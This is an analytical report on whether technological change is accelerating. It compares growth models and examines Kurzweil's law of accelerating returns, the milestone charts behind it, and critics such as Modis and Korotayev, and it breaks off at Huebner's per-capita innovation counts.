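# The Pace of Technological Change: Whether It Is Accelerating and How to Measure It

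## What does it mean for technological change to accelerate?

Accelerating change is the idea that technology advances faster over time. Versions of it go back more than a century. Its best-known advocate today is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who holds that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce further advances. His critics answer that the inventions of about 1880 to 1960, such as the car and antibiotics, changed ordinary life more than anything since. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "faster", which can refer to several quantities. Even a single quantity can speed up in one mathematical sense while holding steady in another.

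### Five things that people call the pace of change

In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, a chapter of *Social Acceleration* (2013), the sociologist Hartmut Rosa defines acceleration as a rise in some quantity per unit of time. The quantity might be distance travelled, goods produced or jobs per working life. Five quantities recur in arguments about technology.

One meaning of acceleration is a rise in the number of inventions per decade. Counting inventions requires a rule about what qualifies, and the result depends heavily on that rule. Max Roser's essay *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023) places major inventions on a timeline that begins with stone tools 3.4 million years ago. On a uniform scale, nearly all of them cluster near the present, and almost any reasonable list would show the same pattern over so long a span. But the timeline can't establish whether the past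 fifty years produced more major inventions than the fifty before them, because that answer could easily depend on which inventions are listed.

Engineers tend to prefer measuring how well a technology performs a given function, such as how fast a vehicle goes, how well a clock keeps time, or how many calculations a dollar buys. These can be measured, but different functions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same technology over the same years. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, reproduces a chart of computer processors on which clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, falls below its long upward trend in 2004. The number of transistors per chip continues on its earlier trend.

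Acceleration can also mean faster adoption, with technologies taking less time to spread from their first users to most of the population. Performance and adoption can change independently. Rosa points out that a faster processor need not change what anyone does with a computer.

Economists usually look at output, either gross domestic product or output per worker. Output is convenient because it puts steam engines and software on the same monetary scale. But it also depends on population, schooling, investment and hours worked, so a change in its growth may have little to do with technology.

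The last candidate is change in daily life, where large gains in performance can have little effect. Rosa cites a 1975 American time-use survey of 2,406 people. Owners of dishwashers spent one minute a day more at home than adults without them, owners of laundry machines spent four minutes more, and owners of vacuum cleaners spent one minute less. Appliance owners may have had bigger homes or more children, so the survey can't isolate the machines' effect. Still, the results fit Rosa's explanation that people use time-saving devices to do more of the task. He also quotes the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who called the definition of "rate of change" an "as yet unsolved problem in the social sciences".

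### Accelerating and steady at once

Two people who agree on what quantity to measure may still disagree about whether it is accelerating, because growth can take different forms. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. In superexponential growth, the percentage rises, so doubling times shrink. In the table, all three start at 100, and the figures in brackets give the growth over the preceding decade.

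| Year | Linear: adds 100 each decade | Exponential: doubles each decade | Superexponential: multiplies by 2, then 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 (+100%) | 200 (+100%) | 200 (+100%) |
| 20 | 300 (+50%) | 400 (+100%) | 600 (+200%) |
| 30 | 400 (+33%) | 800 (+100%) | 2,400 (+300%) |
| 40 | 500 (+25%) | 1,600 (+100%) | 12,000 (+400%) |

In the exponential column, the gains are 100, 200, 400 and 800, so growth accelerates in absolute terms but stays constant in percentage terms. Both "accelerating" and "steady" are therefore correct descriptions, and usage in the literature doesn't settle which to use. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009), a review of theories of runaway technological change, classes both exponential and superexponential growth as "accelerating change". By contrast, an economist would not normally say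 that a country's growth was accelerating if it grew by 3% every year.

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives three examples of exponential growth: a bank account growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, an economy growing at 3% in about 23 years, and computing capacity growing at 60% in 18 months. He argues that exponential growth is common and in itself unremarkable, but that virtually nothing in nature or society grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the second claim in a comment under the post. He noted that the growth rate of the human population rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, which cut the doubling time from roughly 70,000 years to 70. Christiano agreed that such a rise must eventually end.

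People also use "exponential" loosely, for anything that grows very fast. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi denied that computing had followed exponential trends, Kurzweil replied as if Tuomi had called the trends linear, though Tuomi had not. According to Muehlhauser and Rieber's reconstruction, Tuomi was using "exponential" in its strict sense while Kurzweil was using it loosely.

What about the argument that technology must accelerate because it helps to make more technology? A growth equation that Sandberg discusses shows how much this leaves open:

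$X'(t) = g\,X(t)^{\varphi}$

Here $X$ is the stock of knowledge, $X'$ is the amount added per year, $g$ is a constant, and $\varphi$ sets how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more.

- If $\varphi = 0$, existing knowledge gives no help and growth is linear.
- If $\varphi = 1/2$, knowledge grows with the square of time. Each year adds more than the last, yet the percentage rate keeps falling.
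- If $\varphi = 1$, growth is exponential.
- If $\varphi > 1$, growth is superexponential and $X$ reaches infinity at a finite date, so the equation must stop describing the world before then.

Existing technology helps produce new technology in every case except $\varphi = 0$. This feedback ensures that absolute gains rise, but the percentage growth rate rises only if the feedback is strong enough, which has to be determined from data.

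Technology as a whole can speed up even if each individual technology improves at a constant percentage rate. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (1979), John Lienhard found this pattern in fourteen technologies. The accuracy of mechanical clocks roughly doubled every thirty years from 1400 to 1920, including during the industrial revolution. The speed of air travel, starting in 1884, rose about tenfold in thirty years. Established technologies kept the rate they began with, but after the 1830s newer ones tended to start at higher rates. Fourteen cases are weak evidence for a law of history, and Lienhard's extrapolation gave an implausible result. It implied that devices invented in the late 1970s would improve five-million-fold per decade, about five hundred times the gain of the fastest technology in his table.

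### What a logarithmic chart does, and what an S-curve hides

On an ordinary chart, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal amounts. Linear growth makes a straight line, while exponential and superexponential growth both curve upward, so they are hard to tell apart. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 takes as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000. The table's exponential column becomes a straight line on this scale, the linear column gradually flattens, and the superexponential column still curves upward. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) use such charts in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* to look for shrinking doubling times.

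A reader's impression of growth therefore depends on the chart's axes. On linear axes, an exponential curve seems to have a "knee" where it suddenly takes off, but rescaling the axes moves the knee. As Kevin Kenny commented on Felten's post, an exponential looks the same from every point along it.

Kenny also noted that many processes that look exponential turn out to be S-curves, which start slowly, rise steeply and level off at a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve, which Sandberg writes as

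$X'(t) = r\,(K - X(t))\,X(t)$

where $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ a constant. Dividing both sides by $X$ gives the proportional growth rate, $r(K - X)$. When $X$ has reached 1% of the ceiling, that rate is still 99% of its maximum. At 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. With ordinary scatter in the data nobody could distinguish this from constant percentage growth. The absolute gains, meanwhile, go on rising until $X$ reaches half the ceiling. A technology can thus look as if it is accelerating on an ordinary chart for half of its climb, although its percentage rate has been falling from the start.

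A forecaster also cannot reliably find the ceiling by doubling the level reached at the turning point. That works for the logistic curve, but *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes other S-curves in common use. The Gompertz curve typically turns before the halfway mark, and the Weibull curve can turn before or after it. A good fit to past data is a weak guide to future growth. Nagy and colleagues fitted four growth curves, none of them an S-curve, to each of six long records of computing performance. The curves lay close together over the period with data and diverged widely beyond it.

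A series of S-curves can also add up to exponential growth. *Big and Small* (2010) gives the example of particle accelerators. From 1930 onward, the energy of each type of accelerator grew exponentially until it hit a ceiling, and then a new type took over. The record energy across all types rose by a factor of ten billion in sixty years, doubling about every 22 months. Whether growth appears to level off therefore depends on whether one tracks a single type of accelerator or the record across all types.

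### The claim before Kurzweil

The American historian Henry Adams proposed *A Law of Acceleration* in 1904. Using coal as his gauge, he estimated that the useful power the world drew from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, which is exponential growth. The superexponential part of his law rested on an assumption that the doubling had been slower before 1800, taking twenty-five or fifty years. He remarked that the exact period mattered little until the acceleration itself was admitted. Adams also allowed that growth might reach a limit, as a plant's does. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about ever faster technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The phrase is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though writers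 often quote it as von Neumann's. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, described an "accelerating industrial revolution" that had run up against a limit on safety, because technology was running out of geographical and political room in which to expand.

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) brought the idea of accelerating change to a mass audience. It divided the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. People spent 650 of them in caves, masses of people saw print only in the last six, and most everyday goods date from the 800th. Toffler acknowledged that there is no absolute way to measure change. A rate of change is a number of events per interval, so somebody has to define the events. Instead of defining them, he appealed to widespread agreement among scholars, including the economist Kenneth Boulding, who said that almost as much had happened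 since his birth as in all of history before it. Boulding's observation doesn't show that his age was exceptional, because steady exponential growth would produce the same result. As the computer scientist Jim Gray explains in *What Next?*, when a quantity has a fixed doubling time, the next doubling period adds as much as all earlier history, so if something doubles once per lifetime, every generation can truthfully say what Boulding said.

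### A forum tries to measure it

In 2010 a member of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, asked *Is technological change accelerating?* The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had just said in a public talk that he was agnostic about whether it was. The member had vaguely assumed that it was, but then found it "a miserably difficult thing to measure", and invited others to propose a measure and report the velocity and acceleration it gave.

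The replies had little in common. One participant wanted to measure the share of world economic activity that relies on technology 5, 50, 500 or 5,000 years old, but noted that a single product can combine technologies of different ages. A genetically modified tomato shipped by air with a barcode on it depends on ancient farming, the spread of tomatoes to much of the world 500 years ago, and several recent technologies, so it is unclear which age to assign it. Another participant proposed weighing the world's machines. A third pointed to a graph of world GDP, but the linked series was in current dollars, so part of the rise was inflation. A fourth cited processor clock speeds, which had stopped increasing.

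People who counted game-changing inventions also disagreed. One argued that technology advanced much faster from 1890 to 1905, with radio and the spread of the car, than in almost any other period. Another replied by listing lasers, transistors, optical fibre and satellites from the middle of the twentieth century, and added that some early inventions had been delayed by practical limits. Inventors patented turbines in the 1790s, for instance, but nobody could build them until manufacturing became precise enough. If so, a cluster of inventions may appear because one bottleneck was removed, without any lasting change in how quickly people have ideas.

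Participants also disagreed about whose technology counts. One argued that for Yudkowsky's concern, the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, the best available technology matters and the average household's does not. The opening post had leaned toward counting the average household's, because a mobile phone is a modest improvement for someone with a landline and a much larger change for someone who has never had a telephone.

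Two participants objected to the exercise itself. One said they would provide a rigorous trendline if someone first defined technology rigorously. Another criticized asking a quantitative question about "an extremely fuzzy concept". That criticism is fair for technology as a whole, but much less so for clock accuracy or calculations per dollar. One participant asked for narrow domains like these, with more information and less controversy.

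## What does Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns claim?

The LessWrong participants could not agree on a measure for technology as a whole, but *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) had already predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, counted at the rate of progress when it was written. Kurzweil based this prediction on a theory about why evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up. In *The Singularity*, a talk from about the same time, he said that his models were valid both on theoretical grounds and because they matched twentieth-century data. The theory has to be sound in its own right, because a forecast for all of technology over a hundred years goes far beyond any data he had.

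### The argument of the 2001 essay

Kurzweil argues that an evolutionary process speeds up through feedback, because each stage produces methods that help create the next. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives computer design as an example. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers that filled in many of the details. He concludes that the "returns" of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially.

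Success also attracts resources. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005, and its research budgets grew with it. Kurzweil argues that this growth in resources makes the percentage rate of progress itself rise exponentially. He calls this "double" exponential growth, a kind of superexponential growth. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines, on which the doubling time shrinks from three years to one over the twentieth century.

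Kurzweil calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm. Progress within any one paradigm follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, so growth continues only because another paradigm takes over. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil says such timing isn't luck, because pressure for a replacement builds and research money flows to the alternatives as a paradigm matures. He counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth paradigm of computing, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019.

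The remaining premise is that technology continues biological evolution. Kurzweil says the first steps of life took billions of years, the major shifts of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the first tools tens of thousands. By the year 1000 a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. He says "order" grows throughout, meaning how well information fits a purpose, such as survival for an organism or profit for a program that picks stocks. This premise is weaker than the others. Life on Earth and the technology that came out of it form a single history, so they provide only one example to support a law about evolutionary processes in general, and the dates depend on which milestones one picks. The forecasts for computing would follow from the other premises even if biological evolution had never sped up.

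Critics often object that exponential growth exhausts its resources, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until food runs short. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources. One is the order it has already built up, which supplies better tools. The other is the variety around it, which includes mutations in biology, and human ingenuity and changing markets in the case of technology. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computation is possible, but he puts that limit a couple of centuries away.

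### Two ways of looking ahead

Kurzweil argues that people keep underestimating technological change because they hold an "intuitive linear" view. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so they assume the recent pace will continue. He recommends the "historical exponential" view, which assumes the pace itself will keep growing. On a panel, a Nobel Prize winner dismissed worries about self-replicating nanoscale machines because the machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he expected that much progress within 25 calendar years.

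The Human Genome Project shows how much linear and exponential forecasts can differ. Kurzweil (2005) writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome. At that pace, the whole genome would take 10,000 years. If the yearly output doubles every year, it takes a little over thirteen years, and the project finished within its planned fifteen.

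That example supports exponential forecasting for one technology over fifteen years. But someone can reject a straight-line forecast without expecting exponential growth, since progress could also accelerate more slowly or follow an S-curve. Kurzweil also thought in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", although where that knee appears depends only on the chart's axes.

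### From all technology to information technology

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued partly that understanding the brain in time would take a massive acceleration of science. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. The essay's and the book's versions of the law differ, but less than the complaint suggests.

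In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the law "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", and that it could be measured precisely in information technologies. He claimed that the general rate of progress, which he called the "paradigm shift rate", was doubling about every decade, and that the acceleration was itself growing. His 2005 book kept the broad scope but distinguished two rates more clearly. He wrote that the pace of technical innovation in general doubles every decade, while the power of information technologies doubles about every year. In his list of the book's main principles, only information technologies have a second level of growth, in which the growth rate itself increases. In this report's terms, Kurzweil was claiming exponential growth for technology as a whole and superexponential growth for computing.

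In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil states the law more narrowly, saying that "information technologies like computing get exponentially cheaper" because each advance makes the next easier to design. This version omits the second level of growth. He describes the price-performance of computing since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means it grew at a roughly steady percentage rate. He puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, up from about a year in 2001 and 2005. This is consistent with his figure that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book came out, which is 13.5 doublings in roughly eighteen years.

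Kurzweil has largely narrowed the law's definition to computers, but he still expects its effects to reach nearly everything. In the 2024 book he credits the law with exponential improvements across many measures of human well-being. He connects the narrower definition to these broad effects by arguing that other technologies are turning into information technologies. Long Now's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of his talks, quotes him as saying that "information technology is encompassing everything". In the earlier talk he pointed to a clock, a camera and a tape recorder on the table. Their raw materials were worth pennies, he said, and the rest of their value lay in the knowledge that went into designing them.

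This link is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Copying the plans of a house costs almost nothing, but building it still requires paying for land, timber and builders. Kurzweil answers that nanotechnology will make almost any product from cheap materials and information. In 2005 he expected this to happen in the 2020s. Until such machines exist, we can infer little about the cost of houses from a law about the cost of computing.

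### Where the 20,000 years come from

The following calculation is a reconstruction. It sets the rate of progress in 2000 at one "year of progress" per calendar year and doubles it every decade, so that after $t$ years the rate is $2^{t/10}$. Adding it up continuously over the century gives

$\int_0^{100} 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\,(2^{10}-1) \approx 14{,}800$

A cruder method is to apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The table applies both methods to other figures Kurzweil gave.

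| Quantity | Continuous sum | Closing rate of each decade | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 21st century | 14,800 years | 20,460 years | about 20,000 years |
| Progress in the 20th century | 14.4 years | 20 years | 25 years (2001), 20 years (2004 and 2005) |
| Calendar time for the first 100 years of progress | 30 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| Calendar time for the first 20 years of progress | 12.5 years | 10 years | 14 years |
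| Calendar time for the next 20 | 6.6 years | 5 years | 7 years |

The closing-rate method fits most of the published figures, so Kurzweil may have used something like it. It overstates the total because the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. On his own assumption, the century should bring about 14,800 years of progress, roughly a quarter less than he announced. The error does not affect his comparison between centuries, since under either method the twenty-first century contains 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, in line with his "about a thousand times".

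The 14 and 7 years in the last two rows come from the 2005 book and match neither method. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, treats them as the start of a series in which each step takes half as long as the one before, and argues that this reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". Endless halving would fit infinitely many steps into 28 years, but the steps shorten more slowly when the rate of progress doubles every decade. In the continuous sum, successive portions of twenty years' worth of progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 calendar years, and the total stays finite at every date.

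The same confusion surrounds "the Singularity", Kurzweil's name for a period around 2045 when change becomes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, traces the term to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and takes that function to be the rate of progress. But Kurzweil's growth rates never become infinite, and he has described the term as a metaphor.

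Projecting the doubling backwards raises a more serious difficulty. Kurzweil equates doubling the rate with halving the time a paradigm shift takes. If "a few years" in 2000 means four, a shift took 8 years in 1990, 16 in 1980, 32 in 1970, 64 in 1960 and 128 in 1950. Going back only half a century therefore reaches the pace he assigns to the year 1000. He could reply that the doubling began recently, since he says the rate is "currently" doubling. But his figure of 20 years of progress for the whole twentieth century requires the rate to have doubled in every decade. If it doubled more slowly in the early decades, the century contained more than 20 years of progress, and the contrast with the next century shrinks.

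### What is a year of progress?

The calculation treats progress as a quantity that can be added up, like miles or kilowatt-hours. Kurzweil names a rate, the paradigm shift rate, but doesn't say what counts as one unit of progress.

The obvious way to measure this progress is to count paradigm shifts. If a shift took four years in 2000, then the 20,000 years of progress Kurzweil predicts for the twenty-first century equal 5,000 shifts, and the 20 years of progress he assigns to the twentieth equal five. But he counts four in computing alone, from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, which leaves one for all other technology, including aviation, antibiotics and nuclear power. He could count only larger shifts or give each a weight, but the total would then depend on the weights.

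"Order" doesn't provide a unit either. A vaccine and a trading program may each fit their purposes better than their predecessors did, but there is no common scale for adding the two improvements. Calculations per dollar are measurable, but Kurzweil says they double about every year, which would make the total vastly larger than 20,000.

Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a blog post responding to the 20,000-year claim, assumes that progress has to do with human knowledge, understanding or well-being. If progress doubles every decade, it grows 7% a year, and people made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before. The post concludes that this cannot be right under any reasonable definition of progress. The objection is convincing for well-being, since hardly anyone would say that those ten years did as much for human life as farming, writing, sanitation and vaccines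 together. It doesn't apply to computing power, which does grow that way. To support his claim, Kurzweil would have to show that something as important as well-being grows as computing power does, and he hasn't.

Even if people agree on what to measure, the answer depends on how they count it. Suppose some overall capability doubles every decade, and people gain about as much from each doubling as from the one before. It then makes sense to measure progress in doublings. Both centuries contain ten doublings, so the twenty-first brings exactly a hundred years of progress.

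### Feedback when problems get harder

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to the 2005 book, sets out the feedback argument in two equations. Let $W$ be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and $V$ the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

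$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$

Together they make knowledge grow in proportion to itself, so it grows exponentially. To get the second level he adds the resources devoted to computing, $N$, which he assumes to grow exponentially as $c_3 e^{c_4 t}$. Knowledge now grows at the rate $c_2 N V$, and the solution is a double exponential:

$W = W_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\, e^{c_4 t}\right)$

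The 2001 essay printed a different solution, in which the exponent grows with the square of time. Kurzweil called this a double exponential, but it isn't one, because its percentage growth rate rises only linearly. He argues that success in computing attracts more spending, but his equations assume that spending grows exponentially whatever computing achieves. The second level of growth therefore comes from that assumption.

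A small change to the first equation gives a different result. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that $V = e^W$. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed then grows exponentially without any feedback. If computers do the research, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil remarks that innovations generally multiply one another's effects, which is closer to Moravec's assumption than to his own. Kurzweil's appendix works through equations that reach infinity, but he sets them aside because finite matter and energy make infinite knowledge hard to imagine.

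The appendix leaves out the opposite case, in which feedback is too weak for exponential growth. Kurzweil's second equation takes for granted that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. But researchers may solve the easy problems first. To allow for that, one can divide the growth of knowledge by $W^h$, where $h$ sets how quickly problems get harder:

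$\frac{dW}{dt} = \frac{c_2 N V}{W^h}$

With $h = 0$, this is Kurzweil's model. With constant resources, it is the growth equation Sandberg discusses, with $\varphi = 1 - h$. In that case, any $h$ above zero makes the percentage growth rate fall, even though better computers still help design better ones.

Growing resources can sustain exponential growth in knowledge, but not double exponential growth. For any $h$ above zero, knowledge eventually grows at a steady percentage rate equal to the growth rate of resources divided by $h$. If spending rises by 5% a year and $h$ is 1/2, knowledge grows by 10% a year for as long as spending keeps rising. When spending levels off, the percentage rate starts to fall. Kurzweil could answer that doubling times in computing shortened during the twentieth century, so problems there can't have been getting much harder. But that evidence comes from one industry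 and doesn't establish the value of $h$ in medicine or construction.

### Could the next paradigm fail to appear?

Much of the law's scope depends on the claim that a new paradigm takes over when the old one is exhausted. Without that claim, the law would describe a set of S-curves that each level off. The mechanism Kurzweil proposes, demand for alternatives, is plausible because a stalled industry has good reason to pay for them. But paying for a search doesn't guarantee that a better technology is physically possible or that anyone will find it soon.

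Stated generally, the claim is almost impossible to refute because it has no deadline. If a technology stops improving, a defender can say that it is in the flat part of its S-curve and that its successor is still in the laboratory. A defender can also switch to another measure. According to Long Now, Kurzweil's 2005 talk included processor clock speed in a series of graphs that all showed exponential growth with no overall slowing. Clock speed had fallen below its long-term trend the year before, but this did not count against the law as Kurzweil frames it, because he prefers to track calculations per second per dollar, which kept rising. This preference is sensible because the measure captures improvements in chip design as well as raw speed. But someone who can choose the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that is growing.

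The history of computing gives some support to Kurzweil's law, since a new computing technology successfully took over from an older one four times in a century. But computing is already known to have kept improving, and a fair test would also include technologies that stalled. In the LessWrong post *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, the reviewer suspected Kurzweil of cherry-picking his examples and noted that plenty of technologies have violated his law.

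A testable version of the law would specify a function, a measure and a date in advance. Kurzweil did this for computing in 2001, when he named three-dimensional circuits as the successor to flat chips and predicted that by about 2023 a thousand dollars would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. He gave no comparable test for the paradigm shift rate, on which his figure of 20,000 years of progress depends.

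## Are inventions and discoveries coming faster?

Kurzweil's evidence for a rising paradigm shift rate is a set of charts in his 2005 book that plot milestones in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the same list, both on logarithmic scales. On one list, the first stone tools date from 2.2 million years ago, and the next milestone, the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, comes 1.6 million years later. The steam engine, 225 years ago, comes 125 years before radio, electricity and the car. Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the American Museum of Natural History, and the points fall roughly along one straight line that slopes down toward the present.

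### A line that always ends today

Kurzweil describes this pattern as exponential, but on these axes exponential growth would make a curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed 27 milestones that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had condensed from his collection of lists. He found that a different equation fits them almost perfectly:

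$\text{milestones per year} = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$

Here $t$ is the calendar year. The gap between milestones is about half the time left until 2029, which gives one milestone per thousand years around the year 29, one per century around 1829, and an infinite rate in 2029. This growth is superexponential, since each doubling of the rate takes half as long as the one before. The pace could therefore double in about a decade in the early 2000s without having doubled in every earlier decade, which avoids the difficulty with projecting Kurzweil's figure backwards. But it also implies the infinite rate that Kurzweil rejects.

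In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the line on one of these charts stopped about thirty years before the present. When he extended it to the previous month, it implied that major inventions were arriving about a week apart. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, that such a chart would show a singularity at whatever date it was drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, he would have found a singularity due in 1800. This happens because the time axis measures how long before the chart's date each event occurred. If the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the events' age, they must reach zero at the date the chart is drawn.

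Kurzweil replied to Drum by email that a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis can't validly be extended. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, gave Kelly the same answer and added that the charts are only meant to show that paradigm shifts have accelerated in the past. This answers the objection that the charts imply weekly inventions, but it also means that Kurzweil can't use them to support a forecast of his own. They are therefore useful only if the lists are a fair record of the past.

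### Where the lists came from

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, wrote that the data in these charts came from two of his own articles and were weaker than Kurzweil made them look. Modis had gathered fourteen lists and tried, without much success, to keep them independent. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied one without dates, so Modis added them. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he said the other twelve lists had heavily biased both. One list came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

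Six of the fifteen lists end with the arrival of humans and contain no inventions, so they can't show whether invention is speeding up. The only list Modis found that had dates and ran from the Big Bang to modern technology was Sagan's Cosmic Calendar. It compresses the history of the universe into a single year, so a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. From 570 million to 250 million years ago, Sagan's entries are 40 million years apart, or one per calendar day. For the last 4,800 years, they are 400 to 500 years apart, or about one per calendar second. There is no acceleration within either period, and the drop in spacing between them probably has more to do with the calendar format than with the history of the world.

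Other lists may have a subtler bias toward the present. ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, an article from an American technology policy think tank, points out that novelties stop seeming exciting over time, and suggests that few people remember the exciting ones of the 1960s, such as the computer mouse and the audio cassette. People also divide recent history more finely, so the mastery of fire gets one entry, however many discoveries it took, while the transistor and the internet get separate entries.

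In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a list of this kind from the subjects of major chapters in history books. He found that the intervals between them kept halving, as if history would converge around 2040. He suggested that the pattern might come from how people remember. If they give equal space to the last fifty years, the hundred years before that and the two hundred before those, important events will seem to accelerate toward the present, whenever the present is. A historian in 1525 could have noted that printing reached the West around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later and that the Reformation began 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber also observed that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries.

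### An artificial history with a constant pace

In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil answers disputes about particular dates by saying that people can argue about the details and assumptions behind the charts, but the same powerful trends still appear. If independent authors agree, the argument goes, the acceleration can't come from one person's choices.

We can test this with a hypothetical history. Suppose people make exactly one important invention every ten years for 12,800 years, with no acceleration. Two historians each independently make a list, choosing one invention from 50 to 100 years ago, one from 100 to 200 years ago, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last. They never choose the same invention. The figures in brackets give the gap to the next invention on the list.

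| Period (years ago) | Inventions made | Kept on list A (years ago) | Kept on list B (years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400–12,800 | 640 | 11,000 (6,900) | 8,300 (2,700) |
| 3,200–6,400 | 320 | 4,100 (1,700) | 5,600 (3,700) |
| 1,600–3,200 | 160 | 2,400 (1,400) | 1,900 (600) |
| 800–1,600 | 80 | 1,000 (300) | 1,300 (790) |
| 400–800 | 40 | 700 (440) | 510 (160) |
| 200–400 | 20 | 260 (110) | 350 (230) |
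| 100–200 | 10 | 150 (80) | 120 (30) |
| 50–100 | 5 | 70 | 90 |

The gaps shrink from 6,900 years to 80 on one list and from 2,700 to 30 on the other, even though the true pace is constant. On Kurzweil's axes, a straight line accounts for 97% of the variation in list A and 94% in list B. The gaps average about half the age of the event, which is close to what Korotayev found in Modis's milestones. Any author who leaves out older events in this way will roughly reproduce Korotayev's equation, with the date of writing in place of 2029. Agreement between authors is therefore weak evidence of acceleration if they all leave out older events in the same way.

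Much of the acceleration over hundreds of thousands of years is surely real, because the Stone Age could only have been as inventive as the modern world if an enormous number of important inventions had left no trace. But the charts would look much the same if the pace had been constant. They are least useful for the past two centuries, the period Kurzweil and his critics disagree about, because each list has at most a handful of entries from those years.

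In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. He expected an S-curve instead, with the rate of change soon starting to fall. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that the exponential trend had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared, while his S-curve put the next one around 2033. Checking forecasts against later events is a fairer test than fitting curves to the past, but the result still depends on who picks the milestones. Someone else might count the smartphone, gene editing and large language models as the three missing ones, and Modis has no rule that would exclude them.

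### Innovations per person

With a much longer list, researchers can count events per year instead of measuring the gaps between a few of them. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US naval weapons centre, did this in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), using a chronicle by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 events in the history of science and technology. He took the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by world population.

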